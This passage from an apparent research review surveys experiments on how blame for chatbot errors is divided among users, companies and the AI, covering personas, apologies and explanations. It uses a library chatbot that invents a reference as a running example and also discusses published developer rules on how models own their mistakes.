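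Disappointment explained part of the effect. Castillo and colleagues found that forced users were more likely to rate the experience as worse than they had expected, and that people who did so blamed the company more. This is slightly surprising, since people might be expected to have low hopes of a chatbot they didn't want. One suggestion is that having no alternative makes customers pay closer attention and expect more. The type and severity of the failure also affected how responsible people held the company, so the effect of forced use will differ between a trivial misunderstanding and a serious mistake.

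By this reasoning, users would blame a library more for a chatbot's false reference if it had closed its enquiry desk and sent everyone to the chatbot than if it had kept both, and even a rarely used desk might protect the library's reputation. It is less clear whether Alice would blame herself more if she had chosen the chatbot. The experiments measured blame for the company, which could fall without a rise in either kind of self-blame.

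*The Dark Side of AI-powered Service Interactions* reports interviews with 27 people who had used customer-service chatbots. They accepted part of the responsibility for failed interactions but attributed most of the problems to the companies providing the service. Because they were recalling real failures, their answers are better evidence of actual experience than responses to an imagined visit to a doctor, although they may remember their own part as smaller than it was.

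Castillo's thesis dates from October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Customer-service chatbots then often failed to understand a request, and users noticed at once. Current language models usually understand the request but may give a fluent wrong answer, so someone forced to use one may not discover the failure until much later.

### An AI that drew blame away from a person

In Elish's moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame for a machine. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, found a case in which blame shifted from a person to a machine. They studied smart replies, the short answers that a messaging app suggests and a user can send with one tap.

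Each participant, a student aged between 18 and 25, chatted by phone with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. After five minutes of small talk, the two had ten minutes to agree on a ranking of nine people, the top five of whom would get a place in a lifeboat. The partner followed either an agreeable script, which led the pair to agreement, or an obstructive one, which prevented it. Half of the participants used WhatsApp without smart replies, and half used Google Allo, which offered them. Participants then divided 100% of the responsibility for the outcome between themselves and their partner, and those using Allo could also give a share to the AI.

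When the conversation failed on WhatsApp, participants gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility and themselves 16.5%. On Allo, they gave the partner 64%, themselves 20% and the AI about 16%. Much of the AI's share came from a few people who blamed it heavily, and without the most extreme answers its average was 7.5%. The AI's presence reduced the partner's share but did not significantly change the participants' own. Self-serving bias would lead people to use the AI as an excuse for their own part, but these participants took only 16.5% of the blame without an AI, so they had little to shift.

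The partner never sent any of the suggested replies, so the AI wrote none of the obstructive messages. Participants couldn't know that, and Hohenstein and Jung suggest that participants saw the AI as pushing their partner into uncooperative answers.

A simpler explanation, though it can't be the whole one, is that Allo users divided the same 100% among three parties and WhatsApp users among only two. The AI was also an option after successful conversations, and it received almost nothing then. Participants rated their trust in the partner on a separate scale that forced no trade-off. After failed conversations, trust averaged 3.04 on Allo and 1.92 on WhatsApp. But it was also higher on Allo after successful conversations (5.76 against 4.80), so something about the app itself may have made people warmer towards each other.

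The result suggests that Alice's manager might blame her less after learning that a chatbot supplied the reference. But the comparison is loose. The lifeboat conversation failed because of a stubborn partner, not a false statement, and there was nothing anyone should have checked. Allo, which Google has since discontinued, suggested only a few words at a time, whereas a language model can write the whole briefing. Alice's manager may well blame her more for handing over so much of the work.

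### Generative AI and the duty to check

Newer experiments study systems more like the ones people now use at work. *My Fault, Not AI's Fault* (Du, Lins and colleagues, 2024) compared successes and failures with generative AI in an experiment with 466 participants. In both cases, employees held mainly themselves accountable, but they also held others partly accountable. The imagined patients, by contrast, took little responsibility when the robot failed.

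The difference may arise because a patient goes to a surgery to receive a service, while an employee who uses a chatbot to write a report still has to hand in the report. Du and colleagues also asked about accountability, and an employee can accept that they must answer for a report without thinking that they wrote a bad prompt or should have checked more carefully. Alice could apologise to her manager for the false reference and still feel that the library had let her down. The study is therefore good evidence that workers expect to answer for what they produce with AI, but weaker evidence that they blame themselves for the AI's errors.

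In an experiment described by the business magazine Success in 2026, Wiles and colleagues gave 1,261 managers, directors and executives five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. The researchers told one group that the documents came from an unnamed AI tool, another that they came from a human colleague called Alex, and a third that they came from an AI team member called Alex-3. They counted 813 of the responses as reliable.

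The label made little difference to any of these. But managers whose companies already treated AI as an "employee" monitored the documents 16% less closely when they thought Alex-3 had written them than when they thought an unnamed tool had. They also relied more on other people to catch what they missed. This result comes from one subgroup of a larger sample, so it needs to be replicated.

Managers who check less have more reason to blame themselves when they miss an error. They may not do so, because someone who expects a colleague to review the document next can see the missed error as the colleague's responsibility. Researchers could test whether people blame themselves by giving them a false reference, recording whether they looked it up, and then asking separately whether they had written a poor prompt and whether they should have checked. Varying how clear the prompt was and how easy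 the reference was to look up would show whether people blame themselves for what they could have done differently.

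## Human-like personas and their effect on blame

Some managers checked documents less closely when they thought an AI team member called Alex-3 had written them. A chatbot's persona is the name, voice, character and manner of speaking that a company gives it, and it might also change whom people blame for a mistake. Suppose the library calls its chatbot Maya and has it greet Alice like a friendly colleague. When the reference turns out to be false, Alice might feel that Maya should have known better, and blame Maya more and the library less. Or she might excuse the error as a small mistake anybody could make, and never wonder what went wrong. The library might escape criticism in both cases, but if Alice blames Maya, she at least knows something needs explaining.

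### Blaming the character instead of the company

The concern that a human-like AI could shield its makers from blame predates ChatGPT. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned of an "accountability shift", in which people treat a language model as responsible for its own output and overlook the developers' responsibilities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about phrases such as "the AI decided", and suggests that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

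An AI can be a scapegoat even without a persona. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) gives an example from Stanford Medical Center. In 2020, only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians received early COVID-19 vaccines, while some administrators and remote workers were on the list for them. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed the oversight on "very complex algorithms", and some protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks".

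People seem to blame or credit a machine more when it has a human-like design. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* cites an experiment by Hinds and colleagues in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task. According to *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), people also held an AI more responsible for creating a painting when researchers described the AI as a human-like agent rather than a tool.

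Joo's three studies also measured blame for the people behind the AI. In the first study, 180 people read three stories based on real incidents, such as an AI showing violent videos to children, and divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one, although the AI's average share was only about 8%. Each extra point in their seven-point ratings of the AI's emotions and personality was associated with about four more percentage points of responsibility for the AI, compared with about one for awareness and planning. This is surprising because Gray and colleagues had found that deserving punishment was linked much more strongly to planning and self-control than to feelings.

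These correlations can't show that seeing a mind in the AI caused the blame, so Joo then compared AIs with and without a persona. In the second study the persona was Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee, has a dog and loves *Star Wars*. The 163 participants rated each party's fault separately from 1 to 7. In the third study it was Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar, and 101 participants divided 100% among the parties. The averages were:

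| | Rating, no persona | Rating, Tay | Share, no persona | Share, Tony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| AI management team | – | – | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |

Both personas increased blame for the AI, but blame for the company fell only when participants had to divide a fixed amount of blame. When they rated each party's blame separately, they blamed the company and the programmer slightly more if the AI was Tay, though these differences could be due to chance.

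Because the shares of blame add up to a fixed total, a rise in Tony's share had to lower the combined share of the other parties. If they had all lost blame in proportion to their shares, the company's would have dropped only to about 28%, but it dropped to 23%. The extra drop could be real scapegoating, but the evidence is thin. Joo used one-sided tests, which are more lenient, and neither the rise in the AI's share nor the fall in the company's would have been significant under the usual two-sided test. The programmer's share also rose.

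Joo also told participants that Tony had "situational awareness" and could make intentional decisions, so they were responding to more than a name and a guitar. They read about the AI rather than using it, and they took part in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The results are decent evidence that a persona leads people to put some blame on an AI, but weak evidence that it reduces blame on the company.

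Other findings count against a strong shielding effect. In the experiments with a robot at a doctor's surgery, people held the firm equally responsible whether the robot was friendly or plain. Among the mock jurors studied by Nguyen and colleagues, the fault jurors assigned to an AI barely correlated with how much agency or feeling they saw in the AI systems they used themselves. However, two thirds of the jurors saw no feeling in those systems, which left little variation to correlate with fault.

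One reason the connection is so loose may be that seeing a mind in an AI affects blame only indirectly. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) studied an AI that made wrong classifications and found that people's blame for each party depended on whether they thought it should and could have prevented the error. If so, although Maya's cheerful greeting makes the chatbot seem human, it ought to affect blame less than a message claiming to have checked the catalogue, which makes the chatbot seem able to avoid the mistake.

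### Errors that seem normal

Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Normality* that human-like design protects a chatbot's reputation in a different way. People expect other people to make occasional mistakes, so a minor error by a human-like chatbot seems less unusual. Users then make less effort to find the error's cause, and their satisfaction falls less. Two experiments generally supported this account.

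Brendel and colleagues use "attribution" to mean the effort to identify a cause. If users put less effort into this, they might place less blame on the chatbot, the library and Alice herself. In the Path Model, blame begins when someone notices an event that violates a norm, and users may not see an error that seems normal as a violation.

An earlier paper from the same group explained the satisfaction differently. In *Is It Me, or Is It You?*, Hildebrandt, Brendel and Dennis (2024) proposed that a human-like chatbot could satisfy users through their reasoning about causes or through an emotional desire for social contact. In two online experiments with 252 participants, the chatbot affected satisfaction through the desire for social contact.

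The difference matters for blame because Alice may still work out that the library should have tested its chatbot if she simply enjoys talking to Maya, but she won't try if she finds the error too ordinary to think about. The 2024 conference paper's three authors also wrote the 2026 article, and each paper reports two experiments, so the article may draw on some of the same data. It would be unwise to treat the four experiments as independent until the group clarifies how the papers are related.

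*Can you imagine?* (Bernhard, Brendel and Lichtenberg, 2025) comes closest to Alice's situation because it studies chatbot hallucinations. The researchers expected users to penalise hallucinations heavily, as research on algorithm aversion would suggest. In their online experiment, participants who perceived the chatbot as more human were more satisfied with the service, and hallucinations reduced their satisfaction less. The researchers recommend that companies use a human-like chatbot built on a language model.

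Their result concerns satisfaction with a service, which users can judge before an error has affected them. Alice would probably have rated Maya highly on the day she got the reference, but her opinion might have changed after her manager had paid for the mindfulness course. The Brendel group's explanations also depend on how human the chatbot seemed to participants, and enjoying a conversation may itself make a chatbot seem more human.

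Human-like design can also make users angrier. Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, report that about 10% of users behave aggressively towards chatbots, for instance by swearing at them after errors. In their first experiment, 175 people used either a human-like or a plain chatbot that worked properly, and the human-like design did not increase frustration or aggression. In the second, with 201 people, both chatbots made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors led to aggression, especially among impulsive users, and the chatbot's perceived humanness affected this in three ways:

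- It directly increased frustration with the errors.
- It increased satisfaction with the service, which reduced frustration.
- It made frustrated users less likely to choose highly offensive words.

Users who swear at a chatbot don't necessarily blame it, because they may be angry with the company and have nobody else to swear at. But the direct increase in frustration is hard to reconcile with the idea that users readily tolerate a human-like chatbot's errors. The kind of error may explain the difference. The normality account concerns minor errors, while these participants faced one error after another, and people forgive a small mistake more readily than repeated failures.

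In *Who is to blame when AI fails?*, a service research conference paper, Mercieca and Castillo (2026) similarly argue that human-like features raise customers' expectations of a chatbot's competence, responsibility and accountability, so a failure may provoke a stronger reaction. This is a prediction, but it fits the earlier finding by Castillo and colleagues that customers who rated a chatbot as worse than expected blamed the company more. If that happened with Maya, the persona would lead users to blame the library more, not less.

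Whether a persona makes users react more or less harshly may therefore depend on how bad the error is. A wrong page number might look like a mistake anyone could make, while an invented article might strike Alice as a betrayal by a librarian she had come to like. Researchers could test this by varying the persona and the severity of the error separately, then asking users what they think went wrong and who was at fault.

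### Jobs that a chatbot only seems to do

A persona often comes with a job, such as tutor, therapist or librarian. In *Social Misattributions in Conversations with Large Language Models*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2025) say a "social misattribution" occurs when people assign a chatbot a social role, or the qualities of that role, but the chatbot lacks the necessary abilities. Their human example is a popular entomology teacher whose school assigns him a course on the history of music. He plays the clarinet, reads a few books over the summer and answers questions vaguely but confidently. His students, who already admire him, believe he is an expert.

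A user's belief that a chatbot is an expert can grow from a single good answer. The user might first think that it "understood" that ants and termites are not closely related. After a few more answers, the user might think it understands insects as an entomologist does, and eventually trust its advice on a hornets' nest on the porch. Ferrario and colleagues object that chatbots are designed to predict text, and that this function doesn't support the role of expert.

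They distinguish general-purpose chatbots, which users can ask to play almost any role, from specialised ones, whose designers choose the role. They don't study blame, but the distinction is relevant to it. If Alice had told ChatGPT to answer as a research librarian, she would have chosen the role herself. If the library presents Maya as one, it invites her to expect what librarians do, including giving references to works that exist. In terms of the Path Model, the role creates an obligation, which Alice may think of as Maya's, although only the library can meet it.

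Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed in 2023 that people think of chatbots as playing roles, and called this an "antidote to anthropomorphism". Ferrario and colleagues reply that role play is what allows the misattributions to arise. Both could be right about different users. A user who remembers that the chatbot is playing a role will not mistake it for a real doctor, but a worried person asking a "digital psychiatrist" for help has every reason to forget.

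Ferrario and colleagues suggest that organisations publish lists of the roles their chatbots can and cannot properly play. They also recommend deliberate friction, meaning small obstacles that make users stop and think. The library might, for example, make Alice open the catalogue entry before she can copy a reference. Their paper is a philosophical argument and offers no experimental evidence for either remedy. Friction would also annoy users whose references were fine.

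Roles also carry stereotypes about who should apologise. Stedtler and Leventi note that many voice assistants have female voices, and that journalists have described Amazon's Alexa as "hysterical" when it malfunctioned. They cite an experiment by Mahmood and Huang in which male participants preferred apologetic assistants with feminine voices to those with masculine voices. Stedtler and Leventi fear that faulty machines with female personas could strengthen the expectation that women will make amends when something goes wrong. The experiment suggests that "Maya" and "Martin" could get different reactions to the same apology, and that a test of one name may not hold for another. However, it measured preferences, so it doesn't show that people blame a feminine chatbot more than a masculine one.

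### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of a model that has erred

Developers have started to publish rules for their models' behavior, including rules about mistakes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool". Its overview of risks includes "execution errors", in which the assistant understands a task but gets it wrong, for instance by giving incorrect medication dosages. To reduce the harm from such errors, OpenAI wants the assistant to try to avoid factual mistakes, express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. Giving users this information respects their judgment, but it also leaves them with some responsibility for catching the model's errors.

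In December 2025, OpenAI announced further principles for users under 18 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company describes the Spec as its "formal framework for model behavior".

The Spec also affects who is responsible for a persona. OpenAI gives "broad latitude" to businesses that build on its models (it calls them developers, but this report calls them deployers) and lets them override many of its default instructions. If the library built Maya on an OpenAI model, the library would choose the name, the cheerful tone and perhaps the job title. Someone who thought the persona was misleading would have reason to blame the library for it, even if they blamed OpenAI for the model's tendency to invent references.

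Anthropic's rules deal more directly with how a model should regard its own mistakes. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude "to take ownership of its behavior and mistakes" and try to learn from them, as an ethically mature adult would, but they say this doesn't require "self-flagellation" or excessive anxiety. Claude may express any emotions it might have, but in professional settings it should follow norms like those that discourage people from sharing minor feelings at work. Anthropic released the document on 21 January 2026 (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

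Under these rules, Claude should admit that a reference was false without a long display of remorse. That seems sensible, but "ownership" can mean acknowledging and correcting an error in the conversation or bearing its consequences, and a model can only do the first. A user who hears a chatbot accept responsibility gracefully might think the matter is settled when nobody who could compensate them has heard about it.

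A promise to learn could also mislead users. Askell and Carlsmith note that Claude can lack persistent memory, in which case Alice would be wrong to assume that her complaint had taught it anything. They also hold Claude to a standard of honesty that rules out even white lies. The model can best respect both points by stating plainly what was wrong and making no promise about future conversations.

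OpenAI uses the word "tool", while Anthropic uses human terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom". Askell and Carlsmith defend these terms partly because some human-like qualities may be desirable in Claude. If the result about the painting also holds for errors, we should expect users to blame a system more when it seems like a character than when it seems like a tool. But few users will read either document, so any effect on blame would have to come from how the chatbots talk, and ChatGPT can sound as personable as Claude.

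### Testing one design choice at a time

A designer who wants to know how a persona affects blame has to decide on a name, on whether the chatbot refers to itself as "I", on how sorry it sounds and on whether it mentions the company. Research on these choices is uneven:

| Design choice | What researchers have done | Effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Joo gave an AI a name along with hobbies and a personality | The whole package increased blame for the AI; the effect of the name alone is unknown |
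| First-person "I" | Ferrario and colleagues argue that phrases such as "I think" lead users to see beliefs and intentions | Not tested in that paper |
| Expressed remorse | Ashktorab and colleagues compared which apologies people preferred | Not isolated, since a preferred apology need not change who gets the blame |
| Naming the company | Ashktorab and colleagues asked what would happen if an apology blamed the code, the programmer or the company | An open question in their study |

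Remorse such as "I'm so sorry, I should have checked" might soften Alice's anger, but it could also lead her to blame Maya more, because it implies that Maya had both the duty and the ability to check. A plainer message, such as "This reference is wrong", gives Alice less reason to blame Maya.

Naming the company should direct attention to it. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer heavily once the story mentioned it, but the story also described the developer's poor testing. A neutral line such as "The library provides this service" might affect blame much less. It would still tell Alice where to complain, which is useful even if it doesn't change whom she blames.

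An experiment could settle much of this by giving every participant the same false reference and the same correction. Half would use "Maya" and half "the library chatbot". Within each group, half would read messages written with "I", and half of all participants would see the library named in the correction. Comparing the groups would separate the effects of the chatbot's name, the first-person wording and the naming of the library. Participants would rate the blame due to the chatbot, the library, the developer and themselves on separate scales, and the researchers would record who reports the error.

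### When satisfied users stop complaining

Companies usually treat higher satisfaction after an error as a success, and for customers it often is. If Maya misspells a journal's name and Alice finds the article anyway, Alice would waste her time looking for someone to blame. She may also be happier because the conversation was pleasant, which is harmless.

But accountability depends on somebody noticing an error, asking for an explanation and getting it corrected. Suppose the library's chatbot gives 200 false references a month, with or without the Maya persona. Without it, 40 users complain and the librarians soon see a pattern. If only ten complain about Maya and satisfaction ratings rise, the library has less reason to investigate, less evidence to show the developer and fewer known users to warn. Users who never ask why a reference was false may also not check the next one.

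The Brendel group's advice to designers makes this problem worse. They conclude that human-like design matters most for chatbots that are more likely to make errors, such as those running on language models, and less for reliable ones that follow fixed scripts. This makes commercial sense, since users have nothing to forgive when a chatbot makes no errors. But if the group is right about why human-like design works, companies that follow the advice will make users less curious about errors in the chatbots that make the most of them. Users also have difficulty telling which errors are minor. An invented reference, for example, can look like a small slip but lead someone to spend money.

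A library could keep Maya's friendly manner and still find out about the errors. Its staff could check a random sample of references every month, whether or not anyone had complained, and judge the chatbot by the results as well as by its ratings. They could also add a button beside each reference for reporting errors to a librarian, so that Alice could get the error corrected without being angry with anyone or knowing whom to blame.

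## Apologies and explanations after an error

When Alice complains about the false reference, the chatbot will usually be the first to reply, and its reply will almost certainly start with an apology. It could then blame itself by telling her that it sometimes invents references, blame the library's data by citing a gap in the catalogue, or blame Alice by calling her question too vague. Researchers have tested which kind of explanation restores users' trust, but their results conflict, partly because they count very different excuses as "external".

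### Early evidence for admitting fault

The first studies supported admitting the error. Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022), in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, had 37 people interact with AI agents that made mistakes, and varied how sincerely the agent apologised and whether it blamed itself or others. Participants rated agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that shifted the blame. That comparison does not separate the effect of sincerity from the effect of accepting blame, and the sample was very small.

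Research on robots had similar results. According to *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop*, Zhang and colleagues found that after failures of logic, the apology that worked best was one in which the robot blamed itself, such as "Sorry, I was too timid to ask questions". The version that blamed an outside cause was "Sorry, the question was phrased too ambiguously". Ashktorab and colleagues cite another experiment, in which robots kept more trust by reporting a failure in their own speech module than by blaming something else.

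These admissions are easy to forgive. An engineer can repair a speech module, and a timid robot might ask next time. The cause is inside the robot but sounds temporary, and in Weiner's theory a temporary cause lowers expectations only a little. An honest admission about Alice's reference would be much more worrying, because inventing references is a lasting tendency of the model.

*How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust* (Kim and Song, 2021) reports an investment game in which 193 people took advice from an AI agent that then let them down. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, a human-like agent restored trust better by blaming itself, and a machine-like agent by blaming its environment. If so, an apology that suits a chatbot called Maya might not suit one called "the library chatbot".

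### When blaming the data worked better

OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence* summarises a paper of the same name that found a clear advantage for the external apology, though only under some conditions. In its two experiments, participants took advice from either an AI or a human expert. One task, estimating a weight, had a correct answer. The other, scoring attractiveness, was a matter of taste. The advisor first gave accurate estimates and then made a large error, after which it did one of four things:

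- It said nothing.
- It apologised without explanation.
- It apologised and admitted a limit of its own, for instance that the tool did not yet support certain features in the image.
- It apologised and blamed something outside itself, for instance that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images.

The researchers measured confidence in the advice and also reliance, which they calculated as the weight of advice. This is how far people move from their own first estimate towards the advisor's:

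weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it completely. Someone who first guesses 60 kilograms, gets an estimate of 80 from the AI and settles on 75 has given the advice a weight of 0.75.

A bare apology from the AI did not significantly restore either reliance or confidence. After an error and an apology, the weight of advice, a measure of reliance, fell by an average of 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. In the weight task, adding an explanation to the apology increased reliance, and blaming outside information helped more than admitting a limit. Blaming outside information also worked better for the AI than for the human expert. For attractiveness scores, explanations made no significant difference to reliance.

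The researchers think that people assume an AI's competence is fixed. A human expert who admits a weakness can work on it, but an AI's admission seems to describe how it will always behave. Weiner's theory suggests the same reasoning for algorithm aversion. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it, because the two apologies differed both in where they placed the cause and in how lasting it might seem. The AI's admission even hinted at improvement, since a tool that does "not yet" support something may support it later. Participants may not have believed the hint, or may have expected no update before the next image.

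Missing data is also not as far outside the AI as the label suggests, because somebody decided what information to give the system. An apology that blames the data excuses the AI, but people who think about it should blame the developer more. The experiments measured reliance and confidence, so they can't show whether participants reasoned this way.

People are harsher towards the AI, but in McCombs School of Business' *Sorry, Siri*, the researcher Raji Srinivasan reports that consumers forgive a brand faster for an algorithm's failure than for a person's. One assumption could explain both results. "They assume the algorithm doesn't know what it's doing," Srinivasan says. That would give consumers little reason to be angry with the brand, and even less reason to take the algorithm's next piece of advice. Srinivasan adds that consumers are less tolerant when an algorithm imitates a human being.

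### An AI doctor that blamed the patient

In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about how much fish oil to take. The advice contradicted what they already knew. The AI doctor then said either that it had retrieved inaccurate information or that the user had given it too little. Half the participants saw a human-like doctor and half saw an ordinary ChatGPT window. The AI doctor's replies were either warm ("Dear friend, I truly understand your concern") or calm and factual, with dosages and links.

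On a seven-point scale, average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 after the bad advice and rose to 3.88 after the repair, so participants regained about a third of the trust they had lost. Because every participant saw some kind of repair, it is hard to know how much of the recovery came from the apology and how much from reading further advice.

Admitting the fault scored slightly higher on average than blaming the user (3.99 against 3.77). The whole difference came from the ChatGPT window (3.96 against 3.49). With the human-like doctor, who took the blame made almost no difference (4.01 against 4.06). This is nearly the opposite of Kim and Song's result, in which the machine-like agent was the one that gained from an external apology.

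What the apologies actually blamed may explain more of the disagreement than how human the machine looked:

| Experiment | Admission | Blame placed elsewhere | What worked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | It was too timid to ask questions | The question was too ambiguous | Admission, after logic failures |
| AI advisor | The tool lacks support for some features in the image | Its information included no similar images | Blame elsewhere, for reliance in the weight task |
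| AI doctor | The system retrieved inaccurate information | The user gave too little information | Admission, if the doctor was not human-like |

The robot and the AI doctor both blamed what a person had asked, and both did worse as a result. The AI advisor blamed its data, which accused no one, and did better. People may dislike being blamed more than they like an admission of fault. Three experiments with different tasks can't establish this, but researchers could test it by comparing three explanations for the same error: the model's limits, its data and the user's question.

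Blaming the user did not always fail, though. Of the eight groups in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the one with the highest trust after the repair (4.38) saw a warm, human-like doctor who blamed the patient. The group with the lowest trust (3.36) saw the same accusation delivered factually in a ChatGPT window. Each group had only about 65 people, so their exact order means little. But participants received an apology that blamed the user significantly better when it was warm, while warmth made no difference when the AI doctor blamed itself.

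Chen and colleagues conclude that AI doctors "do not always need to assume full responsibility", and suggest that some failures can be fixed by asking users for more detail. That is good advice when the user left something out. But a doctor who needs more information before recommending a dose would normally ask for it first, and a kind apology makes it easy to overlook this duty to ask.

### How an apology moves responsibility

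Most of these studies measured trust. Liao's (2026) master's thesis, *AI: "It's My Fault" or "It's Not My Fault"?*, also measured responsibility. In its online experiment, a team of humans and an AI made a wrong decision. The AI had either a lot of power over the decision or a little, and it apologised by blaming either itself or outside causes.

Trust stayed higher when the AI blamed itself, contrary to the result with the AI advisor, but it did not return to its pre-error level. In every version of the experiment, participants held the AI more responsible after it apologised than before, and its human teammates less responsible. They also trusted the human teammates more after the apology, but did not trust the AI significantly more.

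Liao found that participants assigned the AI more responsibility even when it blamed something else. An excuse can apparently draw attention to whoever makes it. A powerful AI received more responsibility if it blamed itself, whereas an AI with little power received more if it blamed outside causes. Participants may have thought the less powerful AI was making excuses, although the experiment doesn't show why they held it more responsible.

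For Alice, this would mean that she blames the people around the chatbot less after it apologises, even if she never uses it again. The comparison needs care because the humans in Liao's study were teammates who shared in a decision, while the library is an organisation that put the chatbot on its website. Blame might also have fallen simply because participants reconsidered the case between the two ratings. A comparison group that rated responsibility twice without reading an apology would show whether this was the reason.

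### Explanations that tell users what to do next

An explanation can do more than assign fault. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) gave 294 South Korean investors three rounds of hypothetical financial advice. In the second round, some received a poor recommendation and saw the fund lose money. Some of these investors then read an explanation that cited a fall in biotech shares and global interest rates, described the system's limits, and included advice on how to treat later recommendations, for instance by diversifying.

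The error lowered trust considerably, and the explanation helped it recover, in some cases beyond its starting level. Investors who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more after the explanation. Because the experiment compared this explanation only with no explanation, the benefit could have come from its mention of an outside cause, its admission of limits or its practical guidance.

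Market movements are a real outside cause, since even a good adviser will sometimes recommend a fund that falls. But the explanation also included concentration risk, the danger of putting too much money into one sector, and an adviser who recommends a concentrated fund is partly responsible for that risk. It is also odd to count it as a success when investors trust the system more after a loss than before it, unless the explanation gave them a good reason to.

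Explanations may affect users' behaviour more than warmth does. TU Dortmund describes an experiment in which 261 people used conversational AI agents that had a simulated failure. Human-like repair and technical explanations restored stated trust about equally well, but people who read explanations were significantly more likely to keep using the agent.

### Which apology people prefer

Ashktorab and colleagues wrote three kinds of apology for each of three errors. The plain version was just "I'm sorry" and a correction. The empathic version described how the error might have affected Alice, and the explanatory version said what had caused it. The 162 participants compared them in pairs, with these results:

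| Error | Order of preference | Statistically significant differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for a reservation | Explanatory, empathic, plain | All three |
| Stereotyped career advice | Empathic, explanatory, plain | Empathic over both of the others |
| Invented article | Explanatory, empathic, plain | None |

The invented article is the most relevant error here and the only one for which no apology clearly did best. The explanatory apology came closest, doing better than the plain one (p = 0.04), but the researchers required a stricter result because they were making three comparisons. In the explanatory apology, the chatbot accurately said that it generates responses from patterns in its training data and doesn't verify them in real time. This attributes the error to a lasting cause, the kind that should worry users most.

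Participants did seem worried, and they were significantly less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it invented an article than after it gave a wrong reservation time. One participant wouldn't be angry about a single mistake but would probably stop using the chatbot, expecting more errors. This person had lost trust without blaming anybody, so a show of remorse would not have addressed the problem.

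Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people have no model for this kind of apology. A person caught inventing a source is likely to deny it, while a chatbot apologises at once. Alternatively, the replacement source may have mattered more than the wording, since the chatbot supplied the same real article with every apology.

Of the people who chose an explanatory apology, 51% did so because they wanted an explanation. But 12% of those who rejected one complained of excuses or shifted blame. This complaint fits the stereotyped career advice especially well, because the chatbot cited biases in its training set, which some participants took as a justification of sexism. The AI advisor's most successful excuse was also about its data, so blaming the data may work after a technical failure but backfire after a moral error.

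Participants also rated how much control chatbots have over what they do and how responsible they are for it. The average rating was low, at 2.5 out of 7. To explain their ratings, 39% said that a chatbot is just code, 31% mentioned the humans behind it, including users as well as developers, and 30% called it a machine without consciousness. The first and third explanations excuse the chatbot without identifying anyone else as responsible, so a user can be quite sure that the chatbot isn't responsible and have no idea who is.

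Only 4% of reactions to the invented article blamed the error on Alice's input or behaviour, compared with 12% that blamed the user for the reservation error and 10% for the career advice. An apology that called Alice's question vague would therefore have given an explanation that few participants had suggested.

The experiment measured which apology people preferred, but they could prefer one without trusting the chatbot more. They also couldn't choose no apology, although some found the replies too long. Every repair succeeded. When the chatbot offered a second article, Alice replied, "Yes, that sounds right", and thanked it without looking the article up. A real user who had just received a fake article might have had more doubts, and should have.

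### Whether a chatbot can apologise at all

Some philosophers think the search for the right wording overlooks a more basic problem. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) concludes that chatbot apologies are "bullshit", a word philosophers use for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

One argument rests on comparing a chatbot's apology with what a serious apology requires. The philosopher Nick Smith listed twelve features of a full apology. The person apologising sets out the facts, accepts responsibility and has the standing to accept it, which a bystander does not. They recognise the harm they caused and the principle they broke, commit to reform, and feel sorrow or guilt. Smith treats this as an ideal, so an apology can lack some of these features and still count as one.

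A chatbot can set out the facts and address the injured person, but it fails to meet most of the other requirements of an apology. Magnus and colleagues argue that it produces the words because people say such things, and that it is not the kind of speaker whose words could commit it to anything. When the library's chatbot tells Alice that it takes full responsibility, it therefore takes on no obligation. They also argue that a chatbot's apology would matter only if the chatbot were a moral agent, which it is not.

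One reply is that users may only be playing along. In the study of preferences, all three philosophers and their co-authors answer the objection that a chatbot can't literally apologise by noting that users can easily imagine that it has. This justifies studying the words, but they are just as empty, and a user who imagines an apology is no closer to getting one from someone who could act on it.

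Another reply is that people often accept hollow apologies. They don't object when a recorded voice apologises for a long wait, even though it has no feelings about the delay. Ashktorab and colleagues accept that such apologies have some value as politeness, but think they may be insulting after significant harm. On this view, a chatbot can harmlessly say "sorry" for getting a page number wrong, but that is inadequate once Alice's employer has spent money because of its answer.

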